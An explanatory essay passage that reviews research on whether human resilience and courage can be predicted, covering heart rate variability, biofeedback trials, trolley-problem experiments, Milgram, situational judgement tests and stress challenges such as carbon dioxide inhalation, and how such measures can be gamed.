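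Beevers, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Association of Predeployment Gaze Bias for Emotion Stimuli With Later Symptoms of PTSD and Depression*, tracked the eyes of 139 soldiers before they went to Iraq. The soldiers looked at sets of four faces (fearful, sad, happy and neutral) for 30 seconds per set. In Iraq, they reported about once a month on their symptoms and the stressful events they had experienced. Soldiers who looked only briefly at fearful faces reached the threshold for possible PTSD after about 9 kinds of stressful event, while those whose looks lasted about 50 milliseconds longer reached it after about 17.

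Beevers and colleagues tested three measures of gaze on four kinds of face against two sets of symptoms, for 24 tests in all. The result for fearful faces would remain significant after correcting for that many tests, but the weaker links between looking at sad faces and later depression would not. The fearful-face result is worth repeating in a larger sample because it is the only one here that directly estimates how much hardship a person can take before falling ill.

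Combining many measurements could work better than using any one alone. *Pre-deployment risk factors for PTSD in active-duty personnel deployed to Afghanistan* used machine-learning models to predict PTSD in 473 soldiers from genetic, hormonal and inflammatory markers, cognitive tests and self-reported symptoms. The best model caught 89% of later cases and correctly cleared 79% of the soldiers who stayed well. If it did equally well on the 2,160 Marines, it would catch 75 of the 84 cases but also flag 436 men who stayed healthy. About one flagged man in seven would fall ill, roughly the same proportion as with heart rate variability alone, but the model would miss far fewer cases. It may not do as well elsewhere, and Blekic, D'Hondt and colleagues (2025) note that doubts about whether such models generalise have held back their use. Because the inputs included self-reported symptoms, the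 accuracy also cannot all be credited to biology.

Recent reviews have not settled on a marker. *Biomarkers and Mechanisms of Cardiovascular Susceptibility and Resilience to Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2025) favours heart rate variability as a candidate for detecting heart-related risk in PTSD, but notes that the most reliable markers are not yet established. *Prospective biomarkers of posttraumatic stress disorder in children and adolescents* (2026) reviewed 21 studies and found fairly consistent evidence for only one marker, a raised heart rate after the trauma. This marker could help a hospital decide whom to follow up, but it can't be used to measure resilience without exposure to hardship, because it can only be measured after a child has been through a trauma.

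### An attempt to raise the marker

The Guard project also ran the experiment that comes closest to optimising a resting marker. *Heart Rate Variability and Cognitive Bias Feedback Interventions to Prevent Post-deployment PTSD* (Pyne, Constans and colleagues, 2019) analysed 342 soldiers from three groups. One group learned *biofeedback*, watching a live display of their heart rate variability while practising breathing to increase it. Another practised interpreting events less negatively, and the third got no extra training. Soldiers in the first two groups trained for an hour on a laptop, then received an iPod with an app for practising during the deployment. The researchers randomly assigned whole units to groups so that soldiers who lived together would not share their apps with soldiers in another group.

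Neither kind of training reduced PTSD symptoms overall, but both were associated with lower symptom scores in some subgroups. Three months after returning, soldiers trained with biofeedback scored about one standard deviation lower than the untrained group if they were at least 30 and had never been in a combat zone, or at least 45 and had been in one. The other training was associated with a smaller benefit, about 0.4 standard deviations, in soldiers aged 23 to 42 without combat experience.

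Those subgroup results are weak evidence. Pyne and Stanley's earlier report on the same project divided the soldiers at age 26 and found no significant difference at 12 months, whereas the 2019 paper found that older soldiers in the biofeedback group were still better off at that point. The dividing age changed from 26 to 30 or 45 depending on the method of analysis, so the data don't establish where it lies. Older soldiers might really benefit more, perhaps because they practise more conscientiously, but testing that would require a new trial that specified the age group in advance.

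An agency can conclude from the overall result that giving this training to soldiers like these did not noticeably improve their average symptoms, but not that raising heart rate variability is useless. The researchers could not contact soldiers during the deployment and relied on the soldiers' own reports of how often they had used the app. The published comparisons of the groups also do not establish that the training had raised anyone's resting variability by the time the fighting began. The soldiers may not have practised, the practice may have had no lasting effect on their hearts, or their hearts may have changed without making them more resilient. Symptoms were also mild throughout, which left little room for any training to reduce them.

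Another Army trial did check whether training changed the marker. Each platoon at Fort Bragg received either 20 minutes of breathing training with biofeedback or a 20-minute lecture on managing stress (Hourani, 2016, *Testing and Evaluation of a Predeployment Stress Inoculation Training Program (PreSTINT)*). Lewis, Hourani and colleagues (2015), in *Relaxation training assisted by heart rate variability biofeedback*, found at least a short-term effect: trained soldiers had higher heart rate variability than the others during a combat simulation that followed.

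More than a year later, the training had had no overall effect on PTSD symptoms or perceived stress. But the Army had changed its plans and the units had not deployed as expected, so the soldiers mostly did not face the hardship the training was meant to prepare them for. Only 267 of the 891 soldiers provided enough data for the analysis. The marker did change in this Fort Bragg trial, but without the hardship needed to test whether the change helped. The Guard trial included hardship but lacked good evidence that the marker had changed. An agency that wants to raise resilience by raising heart rate variability needs a trial that has both.

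Results from treating people who are already ill are more encouraging. *Heart rate variability biofeedback as a treatment for military PTSD* (2024) pooled studies of service members with PTSD and found that symptoms fell by about 0.56 standard deviations. That is a good reason to offer biofeedback to patients, but relieving an illness is different from preventing one. In *Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults*, Panayotova and Velikova (2026) followed 47 students and saw large falls in stress, anxiety and depression among those who practised biofeedback. The differences from the comparison group narrowed over the study, however, so those falls alone would overstate the programme's benefit.

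### Predicting and causing

A marker can predict illness without helping to cause it. If low heart rate variability itself makes it harder for people to calm down after a shock, anything that raises it should protect them. But if bad sleep both lowers variability and makes people vulnerable to PTSD, raising variability with a breathing exercise that doesn't change their sleep would protect nobody, an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

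Taking the reading before the hardship rules out the possibility that the later illness changed the marker. This was the purpose of Eraly's study, since earlier research had found inflammation in people who already had PTSD and could not show which had led to the other. However, about half of those Marines had deployed before, so a reading taken before this deployment could still reflect the effects of an earlier one. The marker and the illness could also share a cause. Eraly and colleagues adjusted for existing symptoms and considered alcohol, tobacco and depression as possible explanations, but they could not rule out every other cause.

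Even a successful biofeedback trial would not show that raising resting heart rate variability makes people more resilient. Slow breathing might help a frightened soldier directly by giving him something to do when he panics, and the change in his resting heart rhythm might be a side effect. A better test would raise variability in different ways, such as exercise for one group and breathing practice for another, and check whether resilience improved in proportion to variability each time. If both raised variability equally but only exercise improved resilience, variability would be a poor target.

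### How to change a reading without changing the person

*Breathing* is the easiest method. The Fort Bragg soldiers needed only 20 minutes of instruction, and a resident could learn to slow her breath from a free video on the morning of the test. Liang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *A novel integrated training program for police pistol use across multiple operational scenarios*, randomised 80 cadets and found that breathing practice, mindfulness and a combination of the two all raised measures of variability. Slow breathing can backfire if the agency scores people by the Marines' ratio, because it raises that ratio and makes a calm person look vulnerable. Recording the breathing rate would help to detect both the inflated variability and the misleading ratio.

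Drugs also affect the heart's rhythm. *Evaluation of HRV Biofeedback as a Resilience Building Intervention in the Reserve Component* (Hourani and Davila, 2020) found that medication, age, sex and pain were among the main correlates of heart rate variability in reservists, veterans, police officers and firefighters. An agency could therefore raise its average heart rate variability by changing people's prescriptions or enrolling younger residents.

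*Fitness* is harder to classify. The 2025 review of cardiovascular markers cites trials in which aerobic training raised heart rate variability in healthy adults, and notes that exercise helps to treat PTSD. A running club would benefit people in the valley and might make some of them more resilient. But a rise in their heart rate variability would not be evidence of greater resilience, because physical fitness alone could produce it.

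Someone can also tamper with the equipment or fit it badly. If a loose sensor misses the third of the five beats in the earlier example, it merges the gaps of 850 and 790 milliseconds into one of 1,640, and the index rises from 61 to about 811 milliseconds. Software usually removes errors like this, but the Fort Bragg team found that automatic correction sometimes failed and someone had to inspect the beats by hand. A technician whose bonus depended on the score could make corrections that improved it. Even without tampering or a bad fit, readings can be wrong. Hourani and Davila found that all the heart monitors they tested were off by 2.4% until the researchers corrected for the units in which the devices reported time.

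The simplest way to cheat is to send someone else to take the test. Pyne and Stanley dropped one soldier from their study because they had reason to believe that someone else had taken his baseline test, even though no job or promotion was at stake.

### Staying well is not the same as behaving well

Nearly all of this research uses PTSD or its symptoms as the outcome. That covers only part of resilience, since a person can avoid PTSD and still become depressed, start drinking or lose their job. It is an even poorer measure of courage. Soldiers reported how much combat they had seen and how they felt afterwards, but the studies did not record brave acts such as going back for a wounded comrade.

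A person can easily have a low risk of PTSD without having good moral character. In a flood, a man might drive away at the first warning, leave his elderly neighbour behind and sleep soundly for the rest of his life. A woman who wades in to look for the neighbour and finds him too late might have nightmares for years. By the criterion in these studies, he has the better outcome. Even a perfect marker for PTSD risk could favour people who are seldom troubled by what happens to others, and the agency would not want a rescue team of such people.

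## Hypothetical dilemmas and described situations

To judge whether a man will leave his elderly neighbour behind in a flood, which his resting heartbeat doesn't show, the agency could describe the flood and the unanswered door and ask him what he would do. Such questions cost almost nothing and harm nobody. Moral psychologists ask them in the form of *hypothetical dilemmas*, which set one moral consideration against another. Employers use *situational judgement tests*, which describe a problem at work and offer several ways of dealing with it.

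### What a dilemma score should reveal

The best-known dilemma is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. *Consequentialists* judge actions by their results and so favour pulling the lever. *Deontologists* think that some actions are wrong even when they prevent greater harm, and many object to causing the one death.

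Researchers typically present a set of such stories, ask how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one person, and average the answers. The score is meant to show how someone weighs saving more people against not doing harm themselves. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, doubts that it does. He argues that the answers psychologists label "utilitarian" lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook, and that ordinary moral ideas explain them better. A high score can reflect either great concern for the five people or little concern for the one.

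The river agency has a further difficulty because neither answer is the brave one. A trolley score measures what a person thinks is right, not whether they would do it in danger. The agency could write questions closer to its needs, such as whether the man would wade in to look for his neighbour. But using imagined emergencies assumes that what people say about them is related to what they do in real ones. Researchers have tested that assumption most directly with versions of the trolley problem.

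### Six mice and a button

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley problem in a laboratory at Ghent University. Students first rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. A timer started at once. When it ran out, no mouse was shocked, and another experimenter explained the deception.

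A separate group of 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button. In this group, 66% said they would, whereas 84% of the students facing real mice pressed it.

The dilemma scores predicted what the second group said about the imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14. For the real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour. The personality measures were no better at predicting behaviour. Students who accepted more sacrifices in the hypothetical dilemmas tended to score higher on a psychopathy questionnaire (r = 0.24), but psychopathy scores did not predict who pressed the button.

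Students with higher dilemma scores reported less doubt and discomfort about their choice. Among the students who pressed, higher scorers also did so sooner. These results could interest an agency worried about how rescuers cope with hard decisions, though the scores would not predict what the rescuers decide.

### What the critics found

The conclusion rested on one result being significant and another not, which does not show that the two differ. Evans and Brandt (2019) pooled the two groups and tested the difference directly. The difference was not significant (p = 0.32), and the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Given these data, dilemma scores might predict real choices as well as they predict imaginary ones.

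In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the statistical point but not the suggestion that the two links might be equally strong. They had included the smaller group only to check that a dilemma about mice still made sense to people, so it was too small for the comparison. The group facing real mice was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15 and a 97% chance of detecting one as strong as that found with imaginary mice.

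That defence is better at ruling out a strong link than a weak one. By the same calculation, the study would miss a true correlation of 0.10 slightly more than half the time. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 2.74 for the odds ratio of 1.35, which is equivalent to correlations from about −0.11 to 0.27. Personality questionnaires correlate with job performance at about 0.12 when a job is at stake, and the Army's five-question scale correlated with disorder after deployment at about 0.05. The mouse study therefore doesn't settle whether dilemmas are worse or slightly better predictors than the questionnaires institutions already use.

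In another commentary, the psychologists Plunkett and Greene subtracted each student's rating of the deontological option from their rating of the consequentialist one. The difference predicted the real choice a little better, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction loses information, since someone who approves strongly of both options gets the same score as someone who approves of neither. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley problems were meant for studying how the mind handles different kinds of cases, not for comparing people. If so, an agency that ranks volunteers by their answers is using the problems for something they were not designed to do.

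The real choice was also an imperfect criterion. Only about 30 students left the button alone, so there was little variation for any score to predict. The students later said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, so a typical student thought the mice were about as likely to be safe as not. Still, only 12 were completely certain, and most felt very uncomfortable, so they took the situation seriously. Excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results.

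### Real shocks and real money

Later studies used real harm, and their results lend more support to hypothetical answers. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 people choose between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and shocking a third person instead. The recipients were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Two weeks after answering a set of hypothetical dilemmas, participants entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. To spare the pair, participants had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on that person's shoulder.

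This time the hypothetical answers did predict the choice. The paper calls the prediction moderate, and Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay, so the agency should not expect much from such answers. If the correlation were 0.2 (a guess based on those descriptions) and also applied to conduct in floods, about 138 of the agency's 200 volunteers would be steadier than the typical resident, compared with 100 if they were chosen by lottery.

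Participants then watched the shocks being given and faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that people's first decision did not predict their second. This can happen even when two thirds of people repeat their choice, if one option is much more popular. For example, if 79% of people press the button each time and the two choices are unrelated, about a third will switch.

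The switching matters when judging a proxy because a single act is a noisy sign of character. If one real choice cannot predict the next a few minutes later, we should not expect a questionnaire to predict either closely. The second choice was not quite the same, though, because some of the three had been hurt by then and others had not. Participants also gave reasons that a trolley score leaves out. Some thought pain was easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone had already been unlucky. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim at all.

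Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain. He recruited 301 people who had answered six life-and-death trolley questions online four to five years earlier. In the new game, each money bag on the tracks stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley destroyed the bags on whichever track it took. Participants made 15 choices with different numbers of bags on each track. They knew that Dickinson would form groups at random and carry out one member's decision in each, and that this member's own bonus was not at risk.

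Dickinson counted people as utilitarian if they destroyed the smaller number of bonuses in all 12 scenarios where the numbers differed. People who had been consistently utilitarian in the earlier hypothetical questions were 13 percentage points more likely to meet this standard, after adjusting for age, sex and several other characteristics. That corresponds to a correlation of very roughly 0.1 to 0.2, depending on how many people had been consistent in the hypothetical questions.

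He also looked at people who at least once left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bonuses than it cost. People who had done this in the hypothetical questions were 18 percentage points more likely to do it with real money. That is a large difference for such rare behavior, but the paper's percentages imply that only about 14 of the 301 people did it, so the estimate is uncertain. The hypothetical answers did not reliably predict who would pull the lever when doing so saved no bonuses on balance.

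With money at stake, personality traits did not predict immoral choices as Dickinson had expected. He had measured four "dark" traits (sadism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and three "light" ones, such as faith in humanity. Both sets had predicted answers to the hypothetical questions in his earlier study. This time the light traits did not predict choices, and people with darker personalities were, if anything, *less* likely to leave the lever alone when they should have pulled it (2.6%, against 6.8% of the others).

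Traits predicted answers and answers predicted choices, yet traits did not predict choices. This can happen when both correlations are weak. If traits correlated 0.2 with answers, answers correlated 0.15 with choices, and nothing else connected traits to choices, traits would correlate only 0.03 with choices. A study with a sample of 301 would rarely detect a correlation that small.

A short test of *cognitive reflection*, using puzzles with tempting wrong answers, predicted the real choices better than personality did. Each additional puzzle solved, out of six, was associated with a 3-percentage-point higher chance of being consistently utilitarian. Dickinson's game may therefore have partly measured how carefully people read the screen, since someone who misread it could easily destroy five bonuses to save one. The old answers still predicted the new choices after he adjusted for reflection,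 so the carelessness that the puzzles detect does not fully explain the result. Even so, a person's willingness to cost a stranger a dollar is weak evidence of what they will do in a flood.

Together, the two later studies make it more likely than not that hypothetical answers give some information about real choices, but they do not show that the answers give much.

### Ranking people and forecasting the total

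People who argue about the mice often confuse ranking individuals correctly with predicting the right total. Suppose that 80 of 100 residents say they would go in for the neighbour, but only 20 do when the flood comes. The answers are useless for forecasting the total. But if all 20 had said yes, the answers still help with selection, because a resident who said yes has a one in four chance of going in and a resident who said no has none. The correlation between answers and actions is 0.25. Now suppose that 20 say they would and 20 do, but only 4 people are in both groups. The answers then predict the total exactly, even though their correlation with actions is zero.

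The agency needs to rank candidates correctly to choose its rescue team, but it needs an accurate total to tell the government how many residents would help one another in a flood. The evidence against relying on what people say they would do is much stronger for totals than for rankings.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the most famous example. An experimenter told each participant to give a man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reports that 14 Yale psychology students estimated, on average, that about 1% of people would continue to 450 volts. In the experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65%) did. Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked later expected about one person in a thousand to do so. When he asked 110 people what they would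 do themselves, all of them said they would stop before 450 volts.

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange ran a gentler study, *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), which offered people a way to report wrongdoing. An experimenter in Amsterdam told students about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that earlier participants had panicked. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the dangers. In another room the student found forms for anonymously reporting the study to an ethics committee. Of 149 students, 76.5% wrote the message as asked, 14.1% refused and 9.4% reported the study. The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students, and 3.6% of them predicted that they would write the message, while 64.5% predicted that they would report the study.

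In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) describe a case from their own research in which participants could click a switch so that one child rather than five lost a meal in a Ugandan orphanage.

| What people had the chance to do | Share who said they would | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
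| The same (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |
| Obey up to 450 volts | 0% | 65% |
| Report an unethical study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The agency cannot fix forecasts like these by subtracting a standard amount, because the errors go in both directions. Compared with what people really did, they were too reluctant to sacrifice the one in the imaginary mouse experiment and too willing in the imaginary orphanage. Bostyn and Roets point out that the orphans would have had no extra meals without the experiment, that the loss would happen weeks later on another continent, and that taking away a benefit may feel different from causing pain. That reasonably explains why the two studies disagree, but it also means that the correction depends on details of the situation, and the next flood will have details that nobody has studied.

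Colman and colleagues attribute such errors partly to a *hot-cold empathy gap*, the difficulty calm people have imagining how strong feelings will affect them. They cite an experiment in which people said they would give up more money to spare someone mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Inexperience probably adds to these errors, as it does when people rate their own resilience. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) note that hardly anyone has had to decide whom to kill or save, so people asked about it must rely on intuition instead of memory.

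Hypothetical dilemmas can be badly wrong about how many people will act and still rank people correctly by their readiness to act. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of a leading theory of moral judgement, suggests that a change in *response bias* may be enough to explain the mouse result. On this account, people weigh the options in the same way in both settings, but the real situation shifts their threshold for acting. If everyone's threshold shifted equally, the people readiest to act in the hypothetical case would still be the readiest in the real one. The order would change if pressure shifted some people's thresholds much further than others', as it may have done in Milgram's laboratory.

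The studies of mice, obedience and whistle-blowing cannot show which of these happened, because one group made the forecasts and another acted. Bocchiaro and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to the students who acted and found no trait that clearly distinguished the whistle-blowers. With only 14 whistle-blowers, they could have missed a small or moderate difference.

### Situational judgement tests

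Employers who use described situations mostly want to rank candidates, and they choose situations closer to the job. A question for the agency's rescue team might describe a boat with one free seat, a frightened man on a roof who refuses to leave his dog, and a radio message about a family half a mile away. The candidate picks the best and worst of four responses, or rates each one. Test designers usually set the scoring key by asking experienced people which responses work.

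In some tests, candidates say what they would do, and in others they say what a person should do. A candidate who would panic has a reason to lie about what he would do, but he gains nothing by giving an answer he thinks is wrong about what he should do. However, the second kind of test measures knowledge, and a person who knows he should stay with the boat may still leave it.

McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues combined the research on these tests in *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity* (2007). On average, scores correlated 0.20 with job performance, or 0.26 after correcting for unreliable performance ratings. Tests that asked what people should do predicted performance about as well as tests that asked what they would do. Much of what the tests measure overlaps with intelligence and personality, so they added only a little to predictions from those two together.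 In Belgium, Lievens and Sackett (2012) followed medical students who had taken a short video-based test of interpersonal skills when they applied to university. Scores correlated about 0.2 with ratings of how they treated patients as doctors seven to nine years later.

As with personality questionnaires, these are correlations with ordinary work, and they are well below the correlation of about 0.45 between Israeli commanders' routine ratings and soldiers' conduct in combat. Doctors, for example, use their knowledge of how to break bad news every week, but they seldom need courage to do it.

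Coaching raises scores on situational judgment tests. In *The Effects of Coaching on Situational Judgment Tests in High-Stakes Selection*, Lievens, Buyse and colleagues (2012) found that applicants to medical training who had attended commercial coaching scored about half a standard deviation higher than similar applicants who had not. The study was not randomised, so some of the difference may arise because keener applicants were more likely to seek coaching. If the agency took roughly the top 2%, an advantage of that size would make a coached candidate about three times as likely to get in as an equally able candidate without coaching.

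Coaching can teach useful skills or only how to score well. A course that teaches volunteers never to tie a boat to a submerged fence makes them more useful in a flood, whereas one that teaches them to pick the answer mentioning teamwork raises only their scores. Even teaching people the right response may not make them more courageous. Nearly two thirds of the students who read about the sensory deprivation study picked the response most people would admire, but fewer than one in ten of the students who were actually in that situation gave it. The rest probably knew the right response but didn't act on it.

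### The approved answer is free

A described situation is easier to game than most other proxies because saying the right thing takes no effort. Raising a resting heart measurement takes at least a little practice at breathing, and raising a colleague's opinion may take months of good behaviour, but a resident can raise his score on the question about the neighbour just by saying that he would go in. Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018) quotes Bostyn making a similar point about his own students. He says that with hypothetical judgements "we are free to pick the option that is most socially acceptable", since nobody has to live with the consequences.

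Trolley problems have some protection against faked answers, because people disagree about which answer is right. That protection disappears once an agency announces which kind of person it wants. If a rescue service prefers people who would sacrifice one person to save five, candidates will find out and answer accordingly. Questions designed to detect courage lack this protection from the start, because the preferred answer is obvious.

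In the earlier leaflet example, a point gained by gaming the measure cost a fifth as much as a point gained by building resilience, and the gap is wider here. A programme that had to raise the share of residents who say they would help a neighbour could print that answer on a poster. If everyone then gave the approved answer, the question would no longer distinguish between people, and the agency would lose whatever value the question had for selection.

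Sincere answers would not solve the problem either. Milgram's 110 respondents were not competing for a job when they said they would stop, and most of them probably believed what they said.

### What it took to check the answers

The forecasts in the table look so poor because researchers compared them with real choices, which they could create only by inflicting harm or pretending to. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues gave people painful shocks, and Dickinson destroyed small payments. Milgram pretended to hurt a man, and his participants sweated, trembled and stammered. The mice came to no harm, but 59 of the students who decided what would happen to them rated their own discomfort as high as the scale allowed. Studies of situational judgement tests mostly avoided this by using supervisors' ratings of everyday work, so they provide much less evidence about hardship.

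Faking the harm spares the supposed victims, but it works only while participants believe the harm is real. Colman and colleagues argue that Milgram's experiment is now so well known that students may see through any story about electric shocks, and that people who have been deceived remain suspicious for months. Bostyn and Roets reply that some questions about harm and danger cannot be studied without deception, and that a careful explanation afterwards limits the damage. Both could be right, in which case each convincing deception makes the next one a little harder. When experiments use real shocks, ethics committees keep them mild.

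Even these studies did not test the situation the agency cares about. They tested whether people would hurt someone or defy an experimenter, and the person deciding was never in physical danger. The man who says he would wade in after his neighbour is predicting what he would do at some risk to his own life, and no experimenter has tested that prediction.

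## Checking a proxy with small stressors and with hardship that happens anyway

No ethics committee would let researchers risk the man's life to find out whether he would wade in after his neighbour, but researchers have two milder options. They can expose volunteers to a small, brief stressor and see whether their reactions predict how they cope with something worse, or they can measure people who are about to face hardship anyway and see later how they coped. Some of the most informative studies have done both with the same people.

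### A breath of carbon dioxide

A single deep breath of 35% carbon dioxide reliably makes people anxious. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation*, a review from 2026, lists air hunger, a racing heart, chest discomfort and dizziness among the effects of such tests. Healthy people rarely have a full panic attack, but most patients with panic disorder do.

Michael Telch, a psychologist at the University of Texas, and his colleagues gave this test to 158 soldiers who had never been to a war zone and were due to leave for Iraq within three months. Each soldier took one full breath through a mask and held it for five seconds, and the effects wore off in about half a minute. According to NEJM, 32% of the soldiers did not react and 11% panicked. In Iraq, the soldiers reported stressful events and their symptoms every month through an online form.

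Telch's team asked whether the same amount of war stress did more harm to soldiers who had reacted strongly to the gas. That comes closer to measuring resilience than asking who ends up with the most symptoms. In an invented example, 12% of residents with low questionnaire scores are ill in a year without a flood, and 20% are ill after a flood. Among residents with high scores, the figures are 2% and 10%. The questionnaire predicts illness well, but the flood adds 8 percentage points in both groups, so by this measure the two groups are equally resilient.

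As war stress mounted, soldiers who had reacted to the gas with more fear developed more symptoms of PTSD and general anxiety than the others did, but not more symptoms of depression. This held after the researchers accounted for how anxious the soldiers generally were and for any past or present mental disorder, so the gas test added information beyond what an interview and a questionnaire could provide.

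Josephs, Cobb and colleagues (2017), in *Dual-hormone stress reactivity predicts downstream war-zone stress-evoked PTSD*, measured the hormones cortisol and testosterone in saliva from 120 soldiers in the same project, just before the breath and again 30 minutes later. Symptom scores in Iraq could range from 4 to 20 and averaged 5.3. The table gives the estimated change in that score for soldiers who experienced about two more traumatic events a month.

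| Hormones after the breath | Change in symptom score with more traumatic events |
|---|---|
| Both fell | +1.39 |
| Cortisol rose, testosterone fell | −0.61 |
| Cortisol fell, testosterone rose | −0.04 |
| Both rose | +0.37 |

Soldiers in whom both hormones fell were clearly the most vulnerable. Resting levels of the two hormones, alone or together, did not significantly change the effect of war stress. This fits the idea that resilience is a disposition like fragility, which shows more in how something responds to stress than in its state at rest. Adjusting for how afraid the soldiers had felt during the test barely changed the result, so fear and hormones seem to provide separate information.

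This finding is tentative. Neither hormone's reaction significantly changed the effect of war stress on its own, so the finding depends on the combination of the two, and dividing 120 soldiers into four types leaves few of each. The second row implies that soldiers of that type had *fewer* symptoms the more trauma they experienced, which is hard to believe and suggests that the model is partly fitting chance patterns. The same soldiers also had brain scans, genetic tests and cognitive tests, which gave the project many opportunities to find an effect by chance. On average, each soldier completed only four or five of the monthly forms. Josephs and colleagues also point out that they measured symptoms during the deployment and cannot say who went on to develop a disorder.

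Candidates for a rescue team can deny having been afraid, which would make their fear scores misleading. A bodily measure would be harder to fake. Laar, Brummer and colleagues gave the gas to healthy young adults in *Assessment of the autonomic response to a high dose CO2 inhalation challenge*. They concluded that skin conductance, which rises with sweating, may be suitable for recording the response, but heart rate variability may not. Hormones are less practical to measure. Josephs and colleagues had to exclude 24 of 161 soldiers because of hormonal disorders or drugs such as antidepressants.

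### Loud tones and a mild shock

Police officers and firefighters can also expect disturbing events at work. Orr, Lasko and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting post-trauma stress symptoms from pre-trauma psychophysiologic reactivity*, tested trainees at the start of their training. Each trainee heard 15 loud tones through headphones while sensors recorded blinks, heart rate and sweating. The researchers then showed blue and white circles on a screen and gave a half-second electric shock to the fingers after each blue one. Each trainee had set the shock to a level that was "highly annoying but not painful". Finally, they showed the circles without shocks to see how well the learned fear faded.

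Every two months, the researchers wrote to the trainees to ask whether anything traumatic had happened. Ninety-nine trainees who had been through such an event, most often witnessing a death or severe injury, came back for a second assessment. Trainees tended to report more symptoms if their frown muscles had kept responding to the blue circle after the shocks stopped, if they had a lower estimated IQ, or if they had shown more signs of depression at the start. Those who had sweated more in response to the tones reacted more strongly when they later listened to an account of their own traumatic event, although this link just missed statistical significance.

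Given one trainee from the high-symptom group and one from the rest, the combined model would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers picked three predictors out of about 30 and measured their accuracy on the same trainees they had used to pick them. Oddly, trainees with few symptoms had frowned more at the harmless white circle than at the blue one, and Orr and colleagues could only guess why.

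The biggest problem was that none of the 99 trainees developed PTSD, though the researchers had expected about 17% to. They cite similar studies that found no cases among 67 Australian firefighters and one among 138 police officers. People who choose this work may be tougher than average, or the training may protect them. Either way, the "high-symptom" group was the third of these healthy trainees with the most symptoms, so the study shows at most which healthy trainees were slightly more troubled than others.

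### From a mild test to a severe event

A mild test is useful only if the people who react most to it are also those who suffer most in a disaster. This can fail even when each person's symptoms rise steadily with stress. For example, one resident might start with 3 points of symptoms and gain 1 for each unit of stress, while another starts at 0 and gains 2. After one unit they have 4 and 2 points, so the second looks more resilient, but after five units they have 8 and 10, so the first does. Recording the change from before the test, as Josephs and colleagues did with hormones, solves the problem here because the second resident's rise is always twice as large. But it doesn't help with someone who copes easily up to a limit and then collapses.

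Mild tests also differ from disasters in kind. The breath of gas is over in half a minute, and the volunteer has agreed to it and knows it will end. A flooded family may spend a year with damp walls, lost belongings and an unanswered insurance claim. Most of what makes a test acceptable also makes it unlike a disaster, so a more realistic test would be harder to justify.

Basic military training falls between the two. *Resilience as a dynamic process among military recruits* (McDonald, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 657 US recruits before and after ten weeks of it. The recruits' average distress did not change, but those who reported more stress during training got worse. None of the factors tested (personality, social support, past adversity, cognitive ability, gender and trouble managing emotions) altered the effect of that stress.

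One explanation McDonald and colleagues consider is that such differences appear only when stress is severe enough, or matters enough to the person. If so, a mild test could miss the differences that determine who copes with a flood. They also point out that every recruit went through the training, so its shared demands could have harmed vulnerable recruits more without showing up in reports of individual stress. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some recruits to start training and others to wait.

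These studies' findings on intelligence also conflict, which should worry anyone extrapolating from one hardship to another. Among Orr's police and firefighters, those with lower IQ had more symptoms after trauma, but among McDonald's recruits, those with higher cognitive ability became slightly more distressed. McDonald and colleagues suggest that able recruits may struggle with strict discipline and little freedom. Both effects are small, and either could be a fluke. But if both are real, an agency that used a training camp to predict how people would cope with a flood would wrongly mark down the more intelligent candidates.

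So far, the only convincing way to find out how well a mild test predicts people's responses to severe hardship is to compare its results with those responses, as the Texas project did. An agency could then reasonably use the test alone on similar people facing similar hardship. The Texas results support using the gas on first-time soldiers bound for a war. They give much weaker support for using it on pensioners facing a river flood, and none for using it to measure courage, because the soldiers did not have to do anything brave.

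### What researchers may ask of volunteers

Consent is hard to get in an organisation where people are used to obeying. The Texas researchers kept unit leaders out of the sessions where they recruited soldiers, and briefed the soldiers in front of an Army ombudsman. Of the 223 soldiers who came, 184 agreed to take part and 39 did not, which is some evidence that refusing was a real option.

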